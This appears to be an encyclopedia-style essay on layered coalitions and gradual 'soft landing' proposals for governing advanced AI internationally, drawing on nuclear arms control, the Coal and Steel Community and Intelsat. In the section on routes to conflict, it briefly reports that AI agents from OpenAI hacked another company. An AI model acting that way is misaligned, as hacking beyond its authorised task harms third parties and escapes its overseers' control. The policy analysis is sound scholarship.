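# Layered blocs and a soft landing: proposals for an international regime for advanced AI

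## What layered blocs and a soft landing are

Artificial intelligence (AI) spreads easily across borders, but the chips and data centres behind the strongest systems are in a few countries. The United States holds roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times. Companies in the United States and China want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Some also want to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all such work. Governments therefore worry both that the technology might do harm and that a rival might get it first.

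"Layered blocs" and "soft landing" are descriptive labels for a family of proposals for managing advanced AI internationally that start from coalitions of states rather than a single world treaty or agency. These proposals would add the coalitions to existing institutions, give different members different duties, and phase in restraint so that no power suddenly finds itself defeated or shut out. No author appears to have used the two phrases together, and neither has a founding text or a settled definition.

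### The vocabulary

In international relations, a regime is the set of rules, institutions and habits by which states govern one matter between them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) adopts the political scientist Stephen Krasner's definition, which covers the "principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge". States can add to a regime without signing a treaty. The United States and China made one such small addition in November 2024, when they agreed that nobody should delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI.

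A bloc is a group of states that accept common rules on AI and treat members differently from outsiders, for example by selling advanced chips only to members. A group that only publishes principles for anyone to copy is not a bloc in this sense.

A layer is one level of a regime, with its own members and its own duties. (The word has another use in this field: Sabbah and Uziel (2026), in *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, apply it to the technology itself, which they divide into infrastructure, models and social uses.) A simple stack has four layers, and a rule about training very large models shows how they fit together:

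- National law obliges a company to register and test any model whose training uses more than a set amount of compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
- A coalition of states accepts the results of each other's tests and sells advanced chips only to countries that have such a law.
- An agreement between that coalition and its rival covers much less, perhaps a ceiling on the largest training runs, inspectors to check it and a hotline for accidents.
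- A universal body, open to every state, publishes scientific assessments, collects reports of incidents and helps poorer countries to use AI.

Layers with more members impose lighter duties. A state can join some layers and not others, and no layer has authority over the rest.

The term "soft landing" comes from spaceflight and was taken up in economics, where it means slowing an economy without causing a recession. For AI, it means a transition to very powerful systems that is gradual enough for states to adjust without war, collapse or sudden domination by one of them. Writers disagree about whether anyone needs to arrange this. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. On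 that view, the landing would be fairly soft by default. Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced extremely fast since about the summer of 2026 and that developers must slow down so that efforts to prevent risks can keep up.

Progress can be fast without being sudden, so Amodei's observation does not refute Mazarr. It does make his default less comforting, because governments still cannot keep up with a transition in many small steps if the steps come quickly enough. Mazarr allows that perceptions matter as much as reality here, since a government that expects a sudden leap may act on that expectation.

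The most detailed proposal for a deliberate soft landing is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. By contrast, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

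### One institution or many

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed a body for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea. Less than a year later, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that the search for a single institution had faded because AI raises too many kinds of problem, involves too many kinds of actor and comes at a time of poor relations between the great powers. A single institution still had some supporters, including Christoph (2024), whose *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* proposed a treaty-based organisation under the United Nations to regulate AGI development.

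Carnegie instead expected a regime complex, a set of overlapping arrangements with different members, purposes and principles. Cihon and colleagues define the term more strictly, as three or more regimes on one issue, with overlapping members and interactions that may cause trouble. Climate policy is the standard example. It has a UN convention, a scientific panel, several funds, the development banks and coalitions of cities, and no one designed the system as a whole. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, likewise considers a fragmented complex a likely outcome for AI.

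Layered blocs lie between the single institution and the unplanned complex. Like a complex, they have many bodies, but somebody decides in advance what each one does and when the next begins. Such a plan might not survive dozens of governments adding clubs of their own.

Cihon and colleagues studied the history of trade, environmental and other regimes to identify the advantages and disadvantages of centralisation. Central bodies have more power. The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) are so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Without a central authority, regimes can work against each other, as when the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer encouraged substitute chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Taking part in a single body is also cheaper, which matters most to poor states and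 to civil society groups that cannot send people to every meeting.

Speed is an argument against a central body, because agreement among many countries can take a long time. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent, while the round of talks that opened in 1986 took 91 months to get 125 parties to agree to a 38 percent cut. Relying on a single body also concentrates the risk of failure, and the authors think a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation.

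Layered designs most directly address the trade-off between breadth and depth. An agreement rarely has both many members and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate kept its legal obligations few so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A layered regime would avoid this choice by putting strict rules in a small coalition and mild ones in a universal body. Carnegie expected standard-setting for AI to divide this way, with lowest-common-denominator agreements at the UN and more demanding ones among like-minded states.

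The drawback of having several bodies is forum shopping, in which a state that dislikes one body's rules turns to another. Cihon and colleagues point out that the United States has led most of the successful cases, so the danger comes mainly from powerful states. Carnegie adds that rivals such as the United States and China can go further and build competing institutions. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes a similar trade-off for a joint AGI project: a version that the UN does not lead would be more feasible and less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council, but also less legitimate and less likely to include China, "which could lead to racing or conflict". The layer between rivals matters so much because without it the blocs would simply form two camps.

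Arranging a regime in layers doesn't create political will either. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the real problem may be geopolitical. If it is, the same states would also disagree within any new structure.

### Four routes from rivalry to conflict

The case for these designs rests on the claim that they make conflict less likely. Conflict could arise by four main routes, and different features of a layered or gradual regime are relevant to each.

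A preventive attack uses force or sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a capability. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence could give states a reason to launch one. Nuclear powers deter each other because each can still retaliate after being hit. If a rival's superintelligence could disable a country's means of retaliation, that country would have a reason to strike before the rival finished building it. The attacker would target data centres and chip factories, and might use cyber operations or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to use this danger as a deterrent, reasoning that states are unlikely to bid for dominance if they all know that rivals will sabotage the attempt. Mazarr answers that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear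 weapons, and that neither could tell when it was time to strike.

A layered regime includes an agreement between the rivals, with inspection and a pledge not to strike. A gradual regime removes the moment when a government feels it must act now or never. Mazarr proposes such pledges but concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough on their own.

Racing is dangerous even if nobody attacks. Katzke and Futerman argue that competition pushes developers to finish a system before they can adequately control it, and Amodei thinks commercial incentives have the same effect on companies. The literature is vaguer on how an accident would lead to a conflict between states, but mistaken blame is one plausible way. *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, in Homeland Security News Wire, reports that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI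 have already hacked another company. A government hacked this way during a crisis might well mistake the break-in for an attack by another state.

Common safety rules inside a coalition are meant to ease the race among its members, since a company loses less by being careful when its competitors must be careful too. Amodei's plan starts with independent reviewers inside the companies, then moves to shared standards among democracies, and then to global agreements. It also includes strict limits on chip exports. The plan could therefore ease the race among democracies while leaving the race with other countries unchanged or making it worse.

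Much of the fear behind preventive attack is fear of sudden domination. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors did the Aztecs. Katzke and Futerman point out that this scenario requires a sudden leap in capability. If capability improves gradually, other states can build their own systems and stay roughly level, so nobody gains a decisive military advantage. A soft landing therefore targets the leap that the fear assumes. *AI 2040* adds a second safeguard, which is to make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up.

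Blocs alone do not prevent domination. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an online essay, rightly lists domination by "a tightly coupled coalition" alongside domination by one actor. A democratic alliance that races to superintelligence while protected by export controls looks to outsiders like the bid for domination that a soft landing is meant to prevent.

The remaining states have no realistic hope of building the strongest systems. Bremmer and Suleyman, in *The AI power paradox* (2023), expect most countries' access to depend on their relations with a handful of rich states and companies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written in the vocabulary of Chinese diplomacy, complains that "small cliques" are setting exclusive standards of access and calls for the United Nations to be at the core instead. That complaint serves Chinese interests, but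 it can still be fair. The link from exclusion to war is the weakest of the four. More likely, excluded states would join a rival bloc or host work that the first bloc forbids, which would raise the risk of war by the other three routes. Open conditions of membership and a universal layer that delivers something of value should prevent this.

### Why assurance works in one game and not in another

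Much depends on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back than if both raced. In a trust dilemma, each side does best if both hold back, but races if it expects the other to. The table gives illustrative payoffs for state A, where higher numbers are better, and state B's payoffs are symmetric. The two games differ in a single cell.

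| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | 3 in both games | 0 in both games |
| **State A races** | 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, 2 in the trust dilemma | 1 in both games |

Suppose A thinks that B will restrain itself with probability p. Restraint is then worth 3p to A on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always one point more. A would therefore race even if inspectors completely convinced it that B was holding back. In the trust dilemma, racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is worth more once p exceeds one half, and assurance that B will hold back can change A's decision.

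Moving gradually might also make restraint easier to choose. If being the only one to hold back meant ruin, say a payoff of −5 instead of 0, A would need to be about 86 percent sure that B would hold back before restraint became the better choice. If the two sides moved in small steps, so that a betrayed party lost little and still had 0.5, A would need to be only one-third sure. A coalition that can penalize a lone racer by two points cuts the racer's payoff from 4 to 2, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

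Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is already a trust dilemma. A state that races alone risks war with its rivals, loss of control over what it builds and, even if it keeps control, a concentration of power at home that democracy might not survive. They argue that anyone who wants to race because superintelligence will be so powerful must also accept that these dangers are real, though they do not claim to know that it will be that powerful.

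The logic is sound, but it depends on how leaders perceive the payoffs. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote in 2023 that Washington and Beijing both saw AI as zero-sum and feared a rival's lead more than any risk from the technology itself. Assurance will not persuade leaders who think that way. Katzke and Futerman are also hopeful about verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, because they expect a superintelligence project to look quite unlike civilian AI. That expectation is harder to believe while companies build the most advanced systems and sell them to the public.

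### Six questions for any design

Two proposals can share a label and differ in nearly everything that matters. Six questions bring the differences out.

1. Who is in the core? The founding members set the terms, and the shares of computing capacity limit the choice. A core without the United States and China would leave about nine tenths of the world's capacity outside the rules.

2. What does the layer rest on? It may rest on law, on control of chips, on access to a market, on inspection or on a threat. A layer that rests on promises alone has the weakness that Mazarr admits in his own proposal.

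3. What is phased? Duties, membership and the technology itself can each come in by stages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, and contains a plan for building up to the full agreement step by step.

4. What triggers the next stage? It could be a date, a number of ratifications, a successful inspection or the result of a test on a model. Tests are the most attractive trigger and the hardest to agree on. The Korea Times notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, with no common benchmark among them.

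5. What do outsiders get? The answer may be nothing, a share of the benefits, a voice, or a route to membership with published conditions. It largely decides whether a bloc grows or provokes a rival.

6. What happens when someone defects? The worst case is breakout, a sudden or secret break from the agreement to gain a lead before others can respond. The other members may expel the defector, cut off its supplies, drop their own limits or resort to sabotage. Civil aviation has a milder precedent, which the Carnegie Endowment describes: states can suspend the voting power of a country that breaks the rules, and all of them are expected to close their airspace to an offending airline. That works because an airline needs other people's airspace. An AI regime would have to find something that a defector needs as badly, and that the other members can still withhold after the break.

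## The nuclear order, from the Baruch Plan to the suppliers' group

Nuclear weapons are a good first test of these questions because governments tried both kinds of regime. Less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed a single world authority over atomic energy. The proposal failed, and over the next three decades governments instead set up several separate arrangements, each with its own members and duties. Nobody designed these arrangements as a whole, but together they are the closest precedent for a layered regime over a dangerous technology.

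### The plan for a single authority

In January 1946 the United Nations created a 12-member Atomic Energy Commission. Two months later a group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer finished the first detailed American plan, the US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). Historians usually call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the two officials who oversaw it.

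The consultants thought that inspection alone would not work. Most of the steps towards a nuclear power station are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector who finds a country processing uranium has not necessarily found anything wrong. They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant run by another body would be proof of a violation. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

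President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch changed it before presenting it. He left mining and refining to private industry and added penalties (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The consultants had left enforcement out because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment, and he wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect a violator. His reason, given in his speech of 14 June 1946, was that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which would leave too little time for debate (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

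Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a counterproposal. States would first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. They would then work out a system of control. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The dispute over the veto took up much of the talks, although critics in Washington, including Acheson, thought it pointless. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, and a veto at the UN would not stop them. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and suggest that Baruch had oversold the issue to the American public and so left himself little room to compromise.

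### Who gives up what first

Everyone had agreed in principle to proceed by stages. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Soviet Union accepted stages at a conference in Moscow in December 1945, mainly because the Western powers agreed to tie the new Commission closely to the Security Council. The talks later got stuck on stages and the veto, which had begun as two parts of the same bargain.

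The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the order of the stages. The United States had a few bombs and the plants and knowledge to make more. The Soviet Union had a large army and its secrecy, since no outsider knew how much uranium it had or how far its scientists had got. The two proposals would have affected these assets as follows.

1. Baruch's sequence began with a survey of the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union would have opened its territory to surveyors while the United States went on making bombs.
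2. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its know-how only when an "adequate" system of control was working. Baruch left the timetable to a future charter, so nobody could tell Moscow when that would be or who would decide.
3. If the process broke down between those two points, the United States would still have its bombs and would also know what resources the Soviet Union had. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could walk away at little cost.
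4. Gromyko's sequence reversed the risk. The United States would have destroyed its arsenal within three months. If the talks on inspection then failed, it would have faced a larger Soviet army, and perhaps a secret Soviet bomb programme, with no bombs of its own.

Small steps would have limited the damage from a betrayal, but they were hard to arrange in 1946. A state can't take back a survey of its mines or the design of a bomb once others have seen it. The American and Soviet governments also disagreed about what each concession was worth, so they had no common scale for balancing them. Any inspection scheme open enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its security.

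American officials had considered gentler sequences. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime science office, proposed starting with free exchange of basic research, followed by inspection and a gradual exchange of information about materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses at the end. A State Department version a month later let one stage begin before the previous one had finished. Either plan would have spread the exposure somewhat more evenly than Baruch's, though the United States would still have disarmed last. Bush opposed giving up the monopoly in one step because the country had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb.

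The American planners also argued over whether to write down any stages at all. According to Wu, Lilienthal's consultants resisted because they feared a schedule would imply distrust of other countries and make it look as if Washington had already settled the plan. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wanted the stages to be as explicit as possible, to show Americans where they would stand if someone double-crossed them. Both sides had a point, since the detail that would reassure Congress was likely to offend Moscow.

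The Soviet position softened a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with its own inspection bodies, inside the Security Council system. In later talks, Soviet delegates would accept periodic visits to declared plants but not resident inspectors, and they offered almost nothing on hidden plants. Ten members of the Commission voted for the American-backed report at the end of 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report's recommendations, in a text held by the National Library of New Zealand, would also have barred governments from using a veto to obstruct inspection, but the Soviet Union could still block the whole scheme in the Security Council. Talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic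 test.

A fairer order of stages would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe consider its failure overdetermined, with more causes than it needed. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he seems not to have greatly feared the weapon or an arms race. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, although Bush and his colleague James Conant had warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years. A trust dilemma requires each side to want mutual restraint more than any other outcome, and neither government behaved as if it did. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. The sequencing problem mattered because it gave each side a sound reason to refuse the other's offer, whether or not its own offer was sincere. The two countries had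 fewer than 20 atomic bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

### The layers that grew instead

The first lasting layer was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. President Eisenhower had proposed it in 1953 under the slogan "Atoms for Peace". It reversed the consultants' approach, since countries would keep their own plants while the agency helped them use nuclear energy and checked that they did not divert material to weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) counted 178 member states. Of the 35 seats on the agency's board, 13 go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the members elect the other 22 for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account.

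The IAEA cannot punish anyone. It reports violations to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force, but the five permanent members can still veto either. The order that emerged was much closer to Gromyko's position on enforcement than to Baruch's.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its nuclear-weapon states are the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to pass nuclear weapons on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material, and they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. About 190 states belong. France and China joined only in 1992, and in 1995 the members made the treaty permanent.

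The NPT avoided the old argument about who goes first by having the non-nuclear states renounce the bomb first and setting no date for the five nuclear states to disarm. Many governments accepted this unequal deal because they had no bomb to give up, wanted their neighbours bound as well, and in some cases had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. Soviet leaders had seen the earlier Baruch Plan, by contrast, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. If that is right, a regime can survive a good deal of inequality between its leading powers and everyone else, but not much among the leading powers themselves.

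Inspection has been unequal too. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, observe that the IAEA's model applies largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything equally invasive.

The superpowers dealt with their own arsenals in separate agreements. In May 1972 they signed agreements in Moscow that capped some offensive missiles and restricted missile defences. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), in force from 1994, cut the arsenals. Each side watched the other with satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Each also sent inspectors, sometimes at short notice, and stationed some around the clock at certain sites to check any vehicle large enough to carry a missile covered by the treaty. A joint commission settled disputes by consensus.

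These treaties could solve the sequencing problem because the two sides had similar things to give up. Both could cut missiles in parallel and count them as they went, while each kept enough to retaliate if the other cheated. Even so, the next treaty in the series, START II, never took effect.

New START, which entered into force in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It replaced permanent monitoring at missile factories with periodic inspections and data exchanges. Both countries paused inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia then refused to resume them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation. President Putin cited Western support for Ukraine, and the United States later revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could properly check the other's compliance.

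The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Russia had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, while President Trump called for a new and better treaty. The expiry left the two largest arsenals without treaty limits or inspections. The NPT and the IAEA continued to operate, which is one advantage of separate layers. But the non-nuclear states accepted their duties partly in return for the nuclear states' promise to disarm, so trouble in the bilateral layer weakens the case for those duties.

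The Nuclear Suppliers Group arose from a gap in the NPT. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not broken the treaty because it had never signed it. Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the following year and published common export guidelines in 1978. The group now has 48 members. It has no treaty or inspectors. Members agree on rules by consensus, and each applies them through its own export licences. Since 1992 they have generally sold reactors and other major items only to non-nuclear-weapon states that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear activities.

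The suppliers' group is the layer of the nuclear order most like a bloc, and it shows how a state might join one layer but not another. France helped found the group while it was still refusing to sign the NPT, so a single treaty in place of both would have left out a major exporter.

Set against the six questions, the plan and the order that replaced it have little in common.

| | Baruch Plan | The layered order |
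|---|---|---|
| **Who is in the core?** | One Authority above all states | The two superpowers, with three other nuclear-weapon states |
| **What does it rest on?** | Ownership of dangerous plants, and punishment | Inspection, export controls and mutual vulnerability |
| **What is phased?** | Transfer of materials, knowledge and finally bombs | Duties, as states add new agreements; disarmament has no date |
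| **What triggers the next stage?** | Left to a future charter | Often a shock, such as India's test |
| **What do outsiders get?** | No settled place, since the plan was meant to be universal | Restricted nuclear trade, with exceptions |
| **What happens on defection?** | Immediate punishment, with no veto | A report to the Security Council, where the veto applies |

### How well the layers have held

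In 1963 President Kennedy feared that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries. There are nine today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves part of the credit. So do the American alliances that gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, though it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Several states gave up weapons or programmes. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the NPT in 1991, after the threats it feared had receded. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their soil to Russia by the end of 1996, in return for promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect their borders. Libya abandoned its programme in 2003 in exchange for better relations with the West.

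Later events were less encouraging. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, in 2011. It isn't clear that Ukraine could have used its inherited warheads, or that Libya was close to a bomb. Other governments may still conclude that a state that disarms first can do little to enforce the promises it received in return, a position Baruch and Gromyko had each wanted to avoid.

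India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so it could not bind them, and all three have nuclear weapons. The penalties for staying out did not last. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998, and the foreign sanctions that followed soon eased. In 2008 the suppliers' group, at American urging, exempted India from its rule requiring full inspection. India gained access to civilian nuclear trade and kept its bombs, a better deal than countries that renounced nuclear weapons get under the treaty. The group's most powerful members wanted India as a partner, and an exclusive group enforces its rules only as strictly as such members want.

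North Korea is the clearest case of breakout. It joined the NPT in 1985, and in 1992 IAEA inspectors found that its declarations did not match their measurements. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The NPT lets any member leave on three months' notice, so a state can build up nuclear knowledge and facilities before leaving. The Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006, but they did not reverse the programme. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. This bore out Baruch's worry about the veto, though it is hard to see what a majority vote would have achieved against a country that already had the bomb.

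Iran stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but built secret nuclear facilities, which an exiled opposition group, rather than inspectors, exposed in 2002. Sanctions and negotiation produced a deal in 2015 that limited Iran's nuclear programme and widened IAEA access. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors were still verifying Iran's compliance after the United States withdrew in 2018, and that Iran reduced its cooperation as American sanctions tightened. The layered order did not stop Israel and the United States from carrying out a preventive attack on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The episode is hard to explain as a failure of verification alone, since inspectors could confirm that Iran was complying but could not keep the United States in the deal.

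The cases provide decent evidence that a layered regime can slow the spread of a weapon to new countries. They provide much less evidence for a soft landing, which would require the leading powers to hold back before they have the technology. Emery‑Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The superpowers capped their missile numbers only after each had built enough to destroy the other.

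### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

Nuclear technology and advanced AI both have civilian and military uses that are hard to separate, set off competition between great powers, and depend on a physical input that few countries can produce. For nuclear weapons that input is enriched uranium or plutonium, and for advanced AI it is specialised chips. These similarities have inspired calls for an "IAEA for AI" and for a chip treaty modelled on the NPT.

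The nuclear analogy is weaker on detection. Chips lack the signs that reveal nuclear programs, such as tremors from tests, missile silos visible in satellite images, and radiation from uranium. A thief can also copy a trained model, whereas a state that wants a second bomb must find more fissile material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a more hopeful study by Baker (2023), who thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. That would help with large training runs, but less with AI-made cyberweapons, which owe their value to secrecy. Emery‑Xu and colleagues write that listing a digital arsenal compromises it, whereas counting explosives does not make them less useful.

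In 1946 nuclear power had no commercial market, so closing or transferring a dangerous plant would have cost the economy almost nothing. AI is already used in many industries, so strict limits would have visible economic costs from the start. But AI's civilian value also gives an international regime more to offer its members. The IAEA attracted members partly by helping them with nuclear energy, and an AI regime might attract more by offering access to useful AI.

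Private developers complicate inspection. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes and could open their own plants to inspectors, but private companies do most of the work on AI, so inspectors would be looking at trade secrets as well as state secrets. International controls can still cover private companies, as the suppliers' group already does with exporters through national licensing. But an AI treaty between governments would achieve little until each of them had effective domestic law.

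Speed may be the most serious difference between the nuclear and AI cases for a layered design. The suppliers published their first guidelines 33 years after the bombing of Hiroshima, and only in response to a nuclear test. Even New START had to deal with new types of weapon, such as hypersonic missiles, that its negotiators had not designed it for. An AI regime that waited for a shock before adding each layer would probably fall behind the technology, which is a good reason to agree on the later layers before they are needed.

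AI also had no event like Hiroshima to show its dangers, and Zaidi and Dafoe think its accident risks are harder to grasp than a bomb's. But they judged in 2021 that the great powers knew far more about each other than in 1946 and that their relations were less zero-sum.

They also point to a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that matters for any deal between the leading countries. Once a country can retaliate after a surprise attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, so both superpowers could stop building without much risk. AI has no obvious point beyond which further advances add little to security, although some strategists hope to create a substitute by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance. Without one, the side ahead in AI has reason to keep going and the side behind has reason to distrust any freeze, much as in 1946.

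## Treaties that began with a few members or on staggered terms

The Baruch Plan would have required every state to commit to the whole bargain at the outset, and the great powers could not agree on who should give up what first. Other negotiators avoided that dispute by asking for less at the start. Six European states pooled their coal and steel in 1951 without waiting for the rest of the continent. In 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat, a consortium for communications satellites, on temporary terms that they promised to renegotiate. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave poorer countries ten years longer than rich ones to cut chemicals that damage the ozone layer. All three regimes lasted for decades, but each had favorable conditions that an AI regime may lack.

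### Coal and steel: a small core

In May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed that France and West Germany place their coal and steel industries under a common authority open to other European countries. He claimed that the scheme would make war between the two countries "materially impossible", since armies needed steel, which was made using coal. Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands joined the talks, and the six countries signed a treaty in Paris on 18 April 1951 without Britain.

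The six members pooled coal and steel only in a limited sense, since mines and steelworks stayed with their owners. The legal summary *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community, ECSC Treaty* explains that the treaty created a common market without customs duties and banned subsidies and discrimination. A High Authority ran the market alongside an Assembly, a Council of Ministers and a court. The Authority could tax production, lend to companies, pay for research and retraining, and approve or refuse mergers. It could coordinate investment plans but could not veto them. In a "manifest crisis" it could set production quotas, but only if the Council agreed.

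The Council's voting rules protected the largest producers. Some decisions needed a majority that included a state with at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel output by value, which in practice meant France or West Germany. At least one proposal for AI borrows from these rules.

Belgium and Italy had weaker industries and insisted on a transitional period, which lasted five years, according to *European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC)*, an encyclopedia article. Levies on German and Dutch coal helped support high-cost Belgian mines, and Italy kept some of its steel tariffs for a while. The High Authority's powers also took effect in stages. Under the *Convention containing the Transitional Provisions*, it could gather information immediately, but its powers over investment began only on a date it would choose after studying companies' equipment and plans.

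Baruch's sequence had also begun with a survey, which the Soviet Union had good reason to refuse. The Coal and Steel Community's survey was easier to accept because it covered all six members at the same time, and none of them kept a bomb while the others were surveyed. Even so, the treaty had opponents in every member country. Communists thought it hostile to the Soviet Union, Gaullists objected to France losing sovereignty, and many steelmakers and Belgian coal producers feared interference from the High Authority.

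France and Germany have not fought since, but mostly for reasons other than the Community. West Germany had no army until 1955. American troops were stationed there, both countries feared the Soviet Union, and both came to depend on the United States for their defence. The High Authority had no control over armies or arms factories. A separate treaty for a common European army would have come closer to making war materially impossible, but the French parliament blocked it in 1954. The High Authority's power was limited even over coal and steel. When a coal glut developed in the late 1950s, it asked the Council to declare a manifest crisis, and the governments refused.

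The Community did settle a specific dispute. After the war the Allies had capped German steel output, and an international body controlled the distribution of coal from the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. West Germany wanted these controls lifted, while France wanted German coal and feared a German recovery it could not monitor. Common rules gave West Germany equal treatment and France continued access to the coal. In terms of the trust dilemma, the Community provided assurance to two governments that already preferred restraint. The peace rested on American protection, and the Community probably made it easier to live with. Its six members went on to found the European Economic Community in 1957.

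Chips are the obvious modern counterpart to coal and steel because both civilian industry and armed forces need them. But no outside power protects both the United States and China, and neither has just lost a war. A small core of American allies could copy the Community fairly closely, while one that included both rivals would have to work without the protection that made the Community safe to join.

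### Intelsat: temporary terms

Intelsat began with one member far ahead of the others. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar 2025), a report for Forethought, describes how the United States could have built a satellite system alone but chose a multilateral one. President Kennedy's government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in poorer countries. It also wanted to forestall the telephone company AT&T, which was planning a system that would mainly serve rich countries. A later US Senate report gives a different reason, that no single company would take on the risk. The two accounts are compatible if the risk lay in covering the whole world, since most of the profitable traffic ran between the United States and Europe.

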